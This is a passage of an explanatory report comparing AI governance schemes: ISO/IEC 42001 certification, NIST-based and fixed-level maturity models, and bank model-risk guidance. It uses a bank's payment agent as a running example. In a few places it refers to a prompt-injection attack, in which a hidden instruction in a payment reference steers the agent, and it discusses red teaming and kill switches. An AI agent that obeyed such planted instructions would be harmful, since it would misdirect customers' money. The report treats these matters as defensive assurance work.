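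Suppose the bank applies for a certificate that covers the agent. The auditor asks who set the £10,000 limit and why, then traces one risk, double payments, through the records. She expects the risk assessment to include it and the statement of applicability to include verification and validation. She checks whether the team set its pass mark before seeing the results, because a mark set afterwards would prove little. She also asks how the engineers chose the 2,000 delayed transfers, whether the test conversations resemble those of real customers, and who approved the release.

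The auditor then turns to the live records. One monthly report shows nine double payments, above the bank's alert level of seven. The alert went off on the 12th and nobody opened it until the 30th, though the bank's procedure allows two days. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, in this case the bank's own. The bank has to refund the customers, find out why nobody read the alert, and check whether other alerts go to the same neglected mailbox. If the extra payments began after the outside developer updated its model, the auditor will also look at control A.10.3, on suppliers, to see whether the bank hears about updates in advance and reruns its tests afterwards.

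The auditor can do all this without having the agent make a transfer. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the bank's management system, so she judges whether the bank's evidence is adequate and whether staff follow their procedures. These checks matter because an unread alert is as dangerous as a software fault and harder for engineers to find in a test.

### What the certificate shows

A certificate would show that, when the auditor visited, the bank had a working system for setting criteria, testing against them and correcting failures. It would not show the agent's error rate or the bank's tolerance for losses. A second bank might release the agent without the repair, leaving it to pay twice in 6% of delayed transfers, with total expected losses of £25,500 a month. If that bank had set its tolerance at £30,000 and its managers had accepted the residual risk, it could qualify for the same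 certificate. The AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so the law would impose some limit, but ISO adds none of its own.

Whether the audit would expose the hidden instruction in the payment reference depends largely on the auditor. An auditor who knew about prompt injection could ask why the bank's assessment of foreseeable misuse left it out, but without that knowledge the auditor might find the records complete. One year of AI-related work is little preparation for spotting an attack that the client has also missed.

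To limit overclaiming, ISO requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability and include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The bank may therefore advertise a certified management system but may not put a certification label on the agent. To find out whether the agent was included and which controls the bank had excluded, a customer would need the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. But the bank only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

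### The case for certifying a process

The argument for this approach is that organisations with very different AI systems can follow the same process. Like NIST, ISO wrote for organisations of any size, in sectors that include health, defence, transport and finance. A hospital's scan reader and a bank's payment agent need different tests, but both organisations can set criteria beforehand, keep the results and investigate failures, and an auditor can check that they did. ISO expects organisations to combine its standard with those for their own sectors, where the specific tests belong. A process requirement may also last longer than a test, because the duty to reassess risks after a significant change still applies to new technology.

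West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, likewise treat ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify as complementary, with certification as one part of a wider set of measures that also includes system testing. According to ISO (2025), certifiers' work under ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of broader schemes for certifying AI products, in which someone could examine the agent itself.

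As with NIST's framework, the variety of uses explains why ISO sets no pass marks, but not why it requires so few specific activities. The event-logging control sets a minimum for every sector, since any organisation that adopts it must keep logs whenever the system is in use. ISO could have written a similar control for attacks, requiring any organisation whose system reads text from strangers to try to subvert the system before release. Organisations could still have chosen the method and the pass mark, and a hospital whose scan reader takes no text could have excluded the control with a sentence of explanation.

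## A maturity model built on the NIST framework

Dotan and colleagues built their 2024 maturity model partly to allow comparisons between companies. Neither NIST's framework nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate ranks one bank's testing above another's, for example. Evaluators use the model to score a company from 1 to 5 on the practices in NIST's framework. Earlier research by Dotan and others had suggested that large companies announced far more than they put into practice. In 2022, 76% of them reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or thought leadership, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log.

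Many older maturity models for AI ethics assume that every company improves in the same order. Microsoft's has five fixed levels and places senior management's support at the last. But in a small firm, the founder often starts the work, and written policies may come later. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it feared its lack of company-wide policies would overshadow the work its staff were already doing. In their own model, therefore, evaluators score each practice separately, and a company can improve its practices in any order.

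### The questionnaire

The model consists of a questionnaire and rules for scoring it. Each item is a statement about something the company does, such as "We provide training about AI ethics to relevant personnel". Dotan and colleagues avoided claims like "Our AI systems are fair" because they wanted statements about actions that an evaluator can verify. They say the questionnaire has 60 statements on nine topics, though their appendix lists 59.

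| Stage of the AI system | Topics | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts; documenting requirements; culture | 14 |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk; transparency; management plan; risk mitigation | 35 |
| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks; monitoring | 10 |

The stages are cumulative. Only the first 14 statements apply while the bank is designing its customer-service agent, but all the statements apply once the agent is live.

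Evaluators also choose the level of detail. They can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they can score each AI system separately or the organisation as a whole. If the bank has five live AI systems, the most detailed version requires up to 295 scores, each with written evidence, while the least detailed requires nine. Dotan and colleagues added the shorter option because many practitioners asked for it. It takes less work, but the bank's four other systems might only sort letters or forecast demand for cash, and a single score for all five would give little information about the one that can move customers' money.

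### Safety testing and monitoring in the questionnaire

Each statement cites the NIST outcomes it covers. No statement cites MEASURE 2.6, the outcome on safety evaluation, although Dotan and colleagues say the statements together cover every NIST outcome. Six statements cite MANAGE 4.1, the outcome on monitoring after release. The table lists the five statements closest to MEASURE 2.6, followed by those six.

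| Statement | Wording | NIST outcome cited |
|---|---|---|
| 4d | Regular evaluation of performance "in conditions similar to deployment" | MEASURE 2.3 |
| 4i | "We regularly evaluate and document security and resilience issues related to this AI system" | MEASURE 2.7 |
| 4l | "We regularly evaluate and document other impacts related to this AI system" | None; an addition to NIST's list |
| 8a | "We demonstrate that this system is valid, reliable, and meets our standards" | MEASURE 2.5, MANAGE 1.1 |
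| 9b | "We monitor this system's functionality and behavior post-deployment" | MEASURE 2.4 |
| 7j | "We implement processes for appeal related to this AI system" | MANAGE 4.1 |
| 9a | "We plan how to monitor risks related to this system post-deployment" | MANAGE 4.1 |
| 9d | "We capture and evaluate input from users about this system post-deployment" | MANAGE 4.1 |
| 9e | "We monitor appeal and override processes related to this system post-deployment" | MANAGE 4.1 |
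| 9f | "We monitor incidents related to this system and responses to them post-deployment" | MANAGE 4.1 |
| 9h | "We implement all other components of our post-deployment monitoring plan for this system" | MANAGE 4.1 |

The missing citation looks like an oversight, but it has practical effects. Statement 4l is the most natural place to score the bank's tests for double payments, since a double payment isn't a matter of security, privacy or fairness. But a bank could satisfy 4l by evaluating some other impact and never testing for double payments. Under statement 8a, the bank also documents the conditions in which the agent falls short, which is close to NIST's advice on recording where a system fails safely. But the bank sets the standards, and none of the 59 statements covers whether the agent can fail safely. Under 6c, the bank documents the residual risk but doesn't have to say whether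 it is within the bank's tolerance.

None of the statements mentions stress testing or red teaming either, so a bank could satisfy 4d with a large set of conversations from an ordinary day. An evaluator who cares about safety would do better to add the text of MEASURE 2.6 to the questionnaire as a separate statement.

### How a statement gets its score

Evaluators rate each statement low, medium or high on coverage, robustness and input diversity. Coverage is how much of NIST's recommended work the company does. Dotan and colleagues explain it at the level of whole topics. For example, a company that evaluates both security and fairness has higher coverage than one that evaluates only security. For a single statement, an evaluator could ask how much of the relevant risk the company's work covers.

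Robustness is how dependably the company does the work. It combines six ideals that Dotan and colleagues extracted from NIST's Tiers for cybersecurity and privacy:

- regular: staff do the work routinely;
- systematic: they follow well-defined policies that apply across the company;
- trained personnel: the people doing it have proper training and clear roles;
- sufficiently resourced: they have enough budget, time, computing power and tools;
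- adaptive: the work changes with the product and its surroundings, and the company has contingency plans for failures;
- cross-functional: senior management and all core business units hear the results and contribute to decisions.

NIST does not expect every organisation to aim for the top Tier, but in this model, meeting more of the ideals always counts as greater maturity. A small firm that sensibly spent little on testing would therefore get a low score.

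Input diversity is the range of people, inside and outside the company, who contribute to the work. Dotan and colleagues took it from the AI framework, where two outcomes deal with outside feedback, rather than from the Tiers. They made it a metric because it matters for nearly every practice. It might be the most useful of the three metrics for the bank. A charity for fraud victims could have warned the bank about the gangs that coach elderly customers.

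To turn the ratings into a score, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Total | Score | Combinations of ratings, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Low, low, low |
| 4–5 | 2 | Medium, low, low; high, low, low; medium, medium, low |
| 6–7 | 3 | Medium, medium, medium; high, medium, low; high, high, low; high, medium, medium |
| 8 | 4 | High, high, medium |
| 9 | 5 | High, high, high |

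A single low rating therefore limits the score to 3. If the bank's engineers tested every plausible fault each week but never consulted anyone else, they would get a 3, the same as a team that was middling on everything. The lowest score is 1, so a company that does nothing gets the same score as one that does a little work badly.

### Testing once and testing every month

Suppose a rival bank launches the same kind of agent. Before release, one engineer delays the confirmation in 2,000 test transfers, finds the double payments and fixes them. The bank then stops testing and has no plan to monitor the agent.

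An evaluator scores the safety testing under 4l. She rates coverage as medium, because the engineer tested one important fault but not a heavy load or an executor's request. Robustness is low because the engineer ran the test only once, and input diversity is low because nobody else was involved. The total is 4, which gives a score of 2. For 9a, the monitoring plan, all three ratings are low, so the score is 1.

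A year later, the rival bank runs safety tests every month and after each update to the language model it rents. It has a written procedure for all its AI teams, trained testers and a budget. It now meets four of the six robustness ideals. It misses the adaptive and cross-functional ones because the tests still cover the same fault and the bank still consults nobody outside the team. Dotan and colleagues give no rule for how many ideals make a high rating. If the evaluator considers four out of six high, the total is 6 and the score rises to 3. If she considers it medium, the total is 5 and the score stays at 2, even though the bank has gone from testing once to testing every month.

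The monitoring plan still scores 1 in both cases. That seems right, because monthly tests of delayed transfers would not show that a gang had started phoning customers.

### What an average hides

Dotan and colleagues offer two ways to average the scores. One gives a separate average for each of NIST's four functions, which can expose some broad problems. A company with a high average for Govern and low averages for the other three may be writing policies that nobody carries out. If Govern and Manage are high but Map and Measure are low, the company may be acting on risks it doesn't understand.

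These averages can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an evaluator scores ten of the bank's practices under Measure, giving safety testing a 1 and the other nine a 4. The average is (9 × 4 + 1) / 10 = 3.7. Another bank with seven 4s and three 3s has the same average but no serious weakness. Adding statements can hide the weakness further, since nineteen 4s and a single 1 average 3.85.

The second way is to group the statements by what Dotan and colleagues call dimensions of responsibility, such as fairness, privacy and security. If safety testing is the only statement in the safety group, that group scores 1, which makes the gap easy to see. This works only if the evaluator scored each statement individually, so a company that chose the nine-topic version can't do it afterwards.

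The result also depends on which statements the evaluator puts in the group. None of them cites MEASURE 2.6, so she has no obvious list to follow. If she adds 8a and 9b, which both score 4, the safety average rises from 1 to 3.

Later work on AI governance has used stricter rules. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, scored four linked steps in applying NIST's framework and used the lowest score as the overall result, so strength in one step could not make up for weakness in another. Under this rule, the bank with nine 4s and a 1 would get a 1. So would a bank that tested perfectly for safety but neglected its environmental reporting, which makes the rule too harsh for a questionnaire on so many subjects.

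A safety gate avoids this problem by setting a minimum only for the practices that matter most. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a maturity model that places one released version of an AI agent on a scale from 0 to 7. The agent earns points for 40 capabilities, but however good its documentation is, it can't rise above level 2 unless test runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours. In a first trial on 30 public agents, the judges saw only code and documents, so level 2 was the highest possible result. Seventeen agents reached level 1, one reached level 2, and the evidence was too incomplete to place the other twelve. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated the levels, but the rule would suit the bank, because a well-written policy doesn't show what the agent does when a confirmation is late.

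### The worked example: OpenAI and Duolingo

To show how scoring works, Dotan and colleagues evaluated two companies on the topic of measuring risk, using one public document for each. OpenAI's was "Our approach to AI safety", a statement of about 1,200 words from April 2023. For Duolingo, the language-learning company, they used an 18-page set of responsible-AI standards for its English test, which uses generative AI to help write and mark questions.

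| Metric | OpenAI | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: performance and privacy only | High: most areas, but not environmental impact or third-party issues such as copyright |
| Robustness | Low: little detail on processes | Medium: detailed goals and procedures, but no proof that staff follow them |
| Input diversity | Low: one sentence about learning from users | Low: no direct engagement with test takers or universities |
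| Total and score | 3, so a score of 1 | 6, so a score of 3 |

In assessing robustness, Dotan and colleagues gave little weight to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, because OpenAI did not give the error rate, explain how it measured accuracy or describe any regular monitoring. Similarly, if the bank claimed that its new agent makes 40% fewer double payments, a customer would learn very little without knowing the original number.

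OpenAI's document also had a section on protecting children. This did not raise the coverage rating above low, because NIST does not list child protection among the areas to measure. Yet harm to children is surely a safety issue, and an evaluator with a separate statement for MEASURE 2.6 could have credited the section there.

The comparison reflects differences between the two documents more than between the two companies, because one is a short public statement and the other a detailed standard for a single product. In December 2023 OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework, a 27-page policy on catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that it suggests plans for highly robust work in that area, but they left it out of the score. An evaluator who included it could reasonably have rated OpenAI's robustness as medium, which would have raised the total to 4 and the score to 2.

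The example also mistakenly describes a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whereas the scale in the main text has five points. Both published scores are consistent with the five-point rule.

### Would two evaluators agree?

Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how evaluators behave, since people may disagree about what counts as evidence or what the same evidence proves. They also expect some companies to be unsure what an aggregate score means. They reply that judging responsibility is inherently subjective, and that the guidelines help people express their judgments in a structured way. Evaluators must write down the evidence and reasons for each score so that others can check them. They must also note whether they found evidence that a company neglects a practice or simply found no evidence.

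This is a good reply when a company uses the model on itself. If two managers at the bank disagree about whether robustness is medium or high, the argument may well lead them to notice that nobody updates the tests. The reply is less convincing for a customer comparing two banks, because the difference between a 2 and a 3 could come from the evaluators rather than the banks. Dotan and colleagues want the model to serve both purposes, but comparing companies requires much closer agreement between evaluators than self-assessment does.

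Naik and colleagues measured agreement for their own maturity model, using language models as judges and fixed rules to convert ratings into levels. 27 of 30 levels stayed the same when the judges saw the same evidence twice, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. If human evaluators behave similarly, the choice of documents could matter more than the wording of the scoring rules, as the OpenAI example suggests. A customer comparing two banks should therefore ask each for the same documents.

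### Trials and later versions

Before releasing the model, Dotan and colleagues tried it in consultations and dry runs with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including members of the NIST team that developed the framework. They describe these people as a convenience sample, meaning they were easy to reach, and used their comments to make the model clearer and easier to use. This kind of pilot can find confusing statements, but it can't show whether companies with high scores cause less harm.

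A larger trial followed the same year, at a hackathon that the non-profit All Tech Is Human ran with the model's developers. According to its report, *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024), 180 active participants submitted 54 evaluations. They could assess their own company from internal information or any other company from public information. The organisers used the results to revise the model. Letting participants choose which company to assess brings in a wide range of cases, but measuring how far evaluators agree would require several of them to score the same company from the same documents.

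In July 2024, IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' association IEEE, released its own edition of the model, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024). Users can still choose the level of detail, the life-cycle stage and the number of systems to assess. Carol Anderson, who had worked on the hackathon, joined as an author.

TechBetter's workshop version, the *Responsible AI Governance Workshop*, changes the procedure more. Participants first rank a product's risks from 0 ("not a priority") to 4 ("top priority"), then assess how well the company governs the top three. They practise on an invented airline whose website chatbot, much like the bank's agent, comes from an outside supplier. Ranking first partly solves the averaging problem, because a bank that put wrong transfers at the top would have to assess its work on them directly, but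 a bank that ranked them fourth could leave them out. TechBetter also has a separate track for buyers. It gives prizes for the best-reasoned answers whatever the scores, so participants gain nothing by overrating their own company.

All these trials are small compared with *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,000 organisations but used a different maturity model.

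### The ethics-washing objection

The most serious objection to the model is that it allows ethics washing, because it mostly scores procedures rather than results. A few statements, such as 8a, concern whether a system meets the company's standards, but the company chooses those standards. As with the ISO certificate, a bank with a lax standard could earn top marks even if its agent often paid twice. Dotan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

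Besides their arguments about context and about gaming direct measures, they point out that NIST made the same choice. They also say that companies feel less pressure to game a model based on a voluntary framework, because the companies are not trying to satisfy a regulator.

The argument about pressure holds only while the scores stay inside the company. All Tech Is Human says investors, buyers and consumers can also use the model to make decisions. If the bank's corporate clients asked for its score before signing a contract, the bank would have a commercial reason to inflate it, even without any legal pressure.

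Companies can game direct measures too, but usually with more effort. The bank could write an impressive testing procedure in a week, but it would probably have to repair the payment software to bring double payments down from 6% to 0.2% in a test that an outsider designed. The evidence requirement helps a little against procedures that exist only on paper. In the worked example, Duolingo missed a high rating for robustness partly because its document did not show that staff followed the standards in their daily work.

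Good procedures can also fail because the results never reach anyone who can act on them. To explore this, Simons and Broniatowski had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply NIST's framework to difficult cases. Its 120 responses generally turned the framework into sensible tasks for each role. They less often connected those tasks to people with the authority to change something, and even more rarely offered a plausible reduction in risk. The framework also suited a conventional credit-scoring model better than an assistant built on a language model, whose risk came partly from how staff relied on it.

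These answers are simulated, a language model scored them, and Simons and Broniatowski say they do not predict how real organisations behave. But the same problem could arise at the bank if a tester found every month that the agent pays twice and reported it to a manager who can't switch the agent off. Under the maturity model, this would count against the cross-functional ideal, one of six, and the bank could still get a high rating for robustness.

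## Maturity models with fixed levels: Microsoft and OWASP

Dotan and colleagues let a company improve its practices in any order and apply the same three metrics to all of them. In a model with fixed levels, the designers describe in advance what each level of a practice looks like and expect organisations to reach the levels in order. A bank that scores 2 on the flexible questionnaire still has to work out what to do next. A fixed-level model describes the next step, but the bank has to accept the designers' view of which steps come first.

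### Microsoft's five levels

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) describes 24 dimensions of an organisation's work on responsible AI, which includes fairness, safety, privacy and security. The dimensions fall into three groups: the organisation's foundations (such as leadership and policy), how its teams work together, and their day-to-day practice. Each dimension has five levels, which the table paraphrases for the two dimensions closest to safety evaluation.

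| Level | Measuring risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | Teams rely on general metrics such as accuracy | Teams wait for outside signals such as user reports, and may not review them systematically |
| 2. Emerging | Teams measure some risks ad hoc, using existing data and looking at predictable failures | Teams sometimes investigate a complaint, but mainly monitor speed and availability |
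| 3. Developing | Teams measure several risks and sometimes collect extra data, but rarely check their methods with specialists | Teams plan monitoring early, review user reports systematically and check for some harms |
| 4. Realizing | Teams have a documented evaluation plan, use a wide range of methods, look for root causes and work with specialists | Teams set clear measurement goals, watch for unforeseen failures and test continuously, for instance by red teaming |
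| 5. Leading | Teams measure risks regularly as part of monitoring, retire outdated data and involve affected groups | Teams have plans for failures, such as shutting down a component, and define safety across disciplines |

Testing becomes managed at Level 4. A Level 3 team at the bank might test for double payments, read about prompt injection and try a few attacks. At Level 4, the team would have written down which errors it measures and how, and it would investigate both how often the agent makes double payments and why.

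Some of the order is hard to defend for an agent that moves money. Plans for shutting down a failing component appear only at Level 5, but the bank needs one when it releases the agent. Regular measurement of risks also comes at Level 5, although NIST treats regular safety evaluation as a basic outcome. In the leadership dimension, senior leaders begin to prioritise parts of responsible AI at Level 3 and the whole subject at Level 4, but a rule against releasing products with major known risks unaddressed does not appear until Level 5. The bank can adopt these measures earlier, but a manager using the model as a plan could easily mistake them for refinements that can wait.

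Vorvoreanu and colleagues tell users to satisfy all the criteria of one level before moving to the next. They describe the model as a map and advise against using it to punish teams, averaging scores across dimensions or assuming that every organisation should aim for Level 5. On Microsoft's project page, they suggest a workshop where people from different business units pick a few dimensions, choose a target level for each and list the actions needed. The bank could therefore work on monitoring for six months and leave its other dimensions alone.

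### The OWASP AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its guidance on software security. It based its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) on its older maturity model for secure software. AIMA came out in August 2025, according to *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* by Cycode, a security vendor. The project's leader presented version 1.0.1 of the assessment toolkit at a conference that October (Meucci (2025), in *AI Inside*).

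AIMA covers eight domains. The table follows the list in SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, a summary of the model.

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI principles | Ethics and societal impact; transparency; fairness |
| Governance | Strategy and metrics; policy and compliance; education |
| Data management | Data quality; accountability; training data |
| Privacy | Data minimisation; privacy by design; user control |
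| Design | Threat assessment; security architecture; security requirements |
| Implementation | Secure build; secure deployment; defect management |
| Verification | Security testing; requirement-based testing; architecture assessment |
| Operations | Incident management; event management; operational management |

Each domain has two streams, one for creating and promoting a practice and one for measuring and improving it. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes three levels, from ad hoc awareness to continuously optimised processes. Level 0 means no appreciable activity. The next table applies this progression to the bank's agent, using illustrative examples rather than OWASP's own assessment questions.

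| Level | Verification | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody tests the agent beyond checking that it runs | Customers complain about double payments and nobody counts them |
| 1 | An engineer delays some confirmations and tries a few attacks before launch | Staff investigate complaints when they have time |
| 2 | The team follows a written test plan, with pass marks, before every release | The team tracks double payments against an alert, and named staff follow an incident procedure |
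| 3 | The team also tests after every change, including updates to the rented model, and revises the tests after each incident | The team rehearses its response and uses incident data to improve its alerts |

On this reading, a team moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it decides beforehand what to test, when to test it and what counts as a failure. At Level 3, the team also learns from the results, so a bank that only reran the same delayed transfers every month would stay at Level 2.

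The SANS Institute, a training organisation, gives a more detailed scale for security testing in *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). At Stage 2, an organisation includes AI systems in its ordinary penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), but not in depth. Stage 3 adds basic imitation of attackers. At Stage 4, the SANS Institute expects a dedicated AI red team and automated attacks that run whenever developers change the software. At Stage 5, testing is continuous. A bank at Stage 4 would automatically try known versions of the instruction in the payment reference against each new release. Its red team could then spend its time looking for attacks that nobody has tried.

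### How an assessor reaches a level

SecurityCareers.help describes AIMA's scoring as a series of yes/no questions. The bank reaches a level in a practice only if it can answer yes to every question up to that level. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus, as in "Level 1+". Meucci describes finer scoring, with answers worth 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1.

The difference matters when work is only partly done. Suppose a question is whether the team tests the agent against its requirements, and the bank has tested its rule on double payments but not its rule on handing executors over to staff. An assessor limited to yes or no has to either overlook the gap or give no credit for the testing, while on Meucci's scale she could give 0.66. But if she added up such fractions across levels, good work at a high level could hide a gap at a low one, much as averages do in the flexible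 questionnaire.

The assessor can also choose between a lightweight and a detailed assessment. The lightweight one relies on interviews and documents, with little checking. In the detailed one, she gathers evidence that people do the work and looks at measures of how well they do it. SecurityCareers.help says the detailed assessment is meant to get past "paper compliance". At the bank, she might ask for the latest delayed-transfer results and watch an engineer run the tests. If another department handles an activity, such as fraud response, she should record this instead of answering no.

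Meucci encourages companies to ask their AI suppliers for a certificate from an AIMA assessment, and rates it above a supplier's internal report. A certificate from the developer of the bank's rented model would be much more useful to the bank if the assessment was detailed rather than lightweight. Even a detailed assessment would grade the developer's work, not the model itself. OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide covers tests of the systems themselves, including their resistance to attack. The bank would need that kind of guide to find the weakness in its payment references, and could use AIMA to check whether it runs such tests routinely.

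### The bank's team on both scales

Suppose the bank's team reruns its 2,000 delayed transfers every month, with a written pass mark of ten double payments. It counts double payments in live use and has an alert, but it does not review customers' disputes. The team has a written plan for switching off the agent. It ran one red-team exercise before launch and has run none since. The AIMA levels below follow the illustrative table above.

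| What the team does | Microsoft (out of 5) | AIMA (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests for double payments | Measuring risks: 2 | Requirement-based testing: 2 |
| One red-team exercise | AI security: 3 | Security testing: 1 |
| An alert for double payments, but no review of disputes | Monitoring risks: 2 | Event management: 1 |
| A plan for switching off the agent | Monitoring risks: still 2 | Incident management: 2 |

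The monthly tests do better on AIMA because it has a separate practice for testing against requirements, while Microsoft's dimension covers the measurement of every risk. The bank's team measures one predictable failure, double payments, very thoroughly, and its work includes the regular testing described at Level 5. But it tests for little else, and Level 3 calls for a wider range of risks.

The red-team exercise produces the opposite result, with a higher level on Microsoft's scale than on AIMA's. Microsoft uses its first two security levels for teams that do not know about AI-specific threats or that apply only traditional methods to them, so ad hoc red teaming appears at Level 3, the middle of the scale. In AIMA, an organisation with no appreciable activity is at Level 0, so a single exercise gets the bank only to Level 1. A customer who saw "3" from one supplier and "1" from another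 might be looking at the same amount of testing.

The plan for switching off the agent shows the drawback of a fixed order most clearly. Vorvoreanu and colleagues place such a plan at Level 5, but the team gets no credit for it in their model until somebody starts reviewing customers' disputes. The bank should review the disputes, because they could reveal the gang that coaches elderly customers. But if a faulty update made the agent send every payment twice, the plan would save far more money that day than the reviews would.

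### Is there only one way up?

Dotan and colleagues object that small firms often act before they write policy. For example, a payments start-up with eight employees might have no AI policy, training programme or governance committee, even though its founder runs test attacks on the firm's agent every week, records the results and can switch the agent off from a phone.

Microsoft's model handles this case better than the objection suggests, because it grades each dimension separately. The start-up would be at Level 1 for policy but could be higher for measuring risks. However, Vorvoreanu and colleagues also say that an organisation's foundations "often must be in place" before its practice can progress. That is plausible for Microsoft, where a product team may need permission and a budget from several layers of management, but much less so for a firm whose founder is also the tester. Some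 Level 5 criteria are also out of reach for reasons unrelated to safety. In AI security, for instance, an organisation can reach Level 5 only if other companies adopt its methods.

The evidence for the order comes mainly from expert opinion. Vorvoreanu and colleagues interviewed specialists and practitioners about which practices they saw as more or less mature, then worked out the levels with 56 experts inside Microsoft. About 90 people took part in total. This is a reasonable way to find out what experienced staff consider good practice, but it does not show that organisations improve in this order. Showing that would require following several organisations over several years. Microsoft's later conference paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), presents the framework more cautiously, as an "initial step towards" a maturity model.

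There is still good reason to ask small firms to keep written records. If the founder falls ill, nobody else may know which attacks the agent failed last month. SANS Institute caps any capability without documented evidence at Stage 2, however good the firm says it is. Cycode reports SANS's view that a 30-person company with a documented Stage 2 is in better shape than a large one that claims Stage 3 without proof. The start-up can keep its weekly test log as evidence without first writing a company-wide policy. The objection therefore applies to models that put policy before practice, but it doesn't excuse a firm from keeping records.

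OWASP's second maturity model, in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, covers AI agents like the bank's and largely avoids a single path. An organisation first classifies each agent by type, from tools that staff adopt without permission to custom agents built in-house. It then checks whether its governance is strong enough for that type. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes six types and four governance levels, while Cycode counts nine types and five levels in the full grid.

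The governance levels also move from occasional to managed evaluation. At Level 1, organisations do some red teaming but have no continuous monitoring. At Level 2, they have formal policies, a named owner and periodic monitoring, and they require people to be involved in high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds real-time dashboards and switches that can pause an agent.

Where governance is too weak for an agent, the organisation can strengthen its controls or reduce what the agent may do. The start-up could become safer without moving up a level by removing its agent's payment tool, an option that a single ladder of levels tends to obscure. Cycode notes that some combinations in the grid are marked "do not deploy" below governance Level 3, so a low level can directly affect release.

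### Do higher levels mean fewer failures?

There appears to be no published study showing that organisations at a higher level of Microsoft's model or AIMA have fewer AI failures. Vorvoreanu and colleagues offer expert judgement, and the published accounts of AIMA explain how to score an organisation but don't compare the scores with later incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model*, another five-level scale, is a guide to an organisation's whole security programme and does not establish whether a particular AI project is secure. Regular testing probably prevents some failures, but nobody has yet measured how many, or whether moving from Level 3 to Level 4 is worth the money.

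Self-assessment makes the question harder to study. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI tools. These answers are hard to reconcile, though Cycode has an interest in the problem because it sells software for finding such tools. It suggests a remedy that takes little work. For each claim in an assessment, the organisation names a record that would prove it and a person who could produce that record within one business day. If the bank says it tests monthly, for example, the named person should be able to produce last month's results in that time.

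A study would also need a fair way to count failures, because mature organisations detect more of them. Suppose one bank's agent makes 60 double payments a month, but the bank records only the six that customers complain about. A second bank's agent makes 20, and its monitoring catches all of them. The second bank records more than three times as many failures as the first, although its agent makes a third as many. Researchers could avoid this by running the same 2,000 delayed transfers on both agents and comparing the results with each bank's maturity level.

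## Bank supervision: testing and monitoring by risk tier

Maturity models grade an organisation, whereas bank supervisors usually start with a single system and the damage it could do if it went wrong. This approach comes from model risk management, the practice of checking the mathematical models that banks use to approve loans, price assets and detect fraud. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because staff use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit.

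### Checking a credit model

Suppose the bank that runs the customer-service agent also has a statistical model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. People who did not build the model validate it. Among other things, they examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the method and data suit the purpose. A model built only on loans from years of low interest rates would worry them. They also look at ongoing monitoring, which shows whether the model still works as the market and the applicants change.

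The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely take the number above 230, so 320 defaults would mean that either the model underestimates risk or something like a recession has hit many borrowers at once. In both cases the bank should stop relying on the 2% figure.

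US supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for objective review by people who understand a model and have enough standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve set out this practice in April 2011 in a letter known as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued matching guidance. According to Tyche Consulting, banks built large departments around the letter for fifteen years, and examiners checked the banks' work against it.

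SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as an opinion piece recounts (American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). Banks therefore have some reason to read supervisors' newer documents closely, even those that impose no duties.

### The revision of April 2026

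On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a less prescriptive text. The OCC issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 26-2. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies kept the three parts of validation but became more flexible about where validators sit in the organisation. According to the OCC (2026), the agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

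Banks should still generally validate a model before using it. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if it adds other controls. Banks should also have the models they buy validated, by their own staff or by outsiders, and document any changes they make to them.

None of this applies to the customer-service agent, because the agencies explicitly excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text). They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. This definition covers the bank's credit model but not fixed rules. It therefore leaves out the payment software's block on repeat payments within an hour, even though that block cut double payments from 6% of delayed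 transfers to 0.2%.

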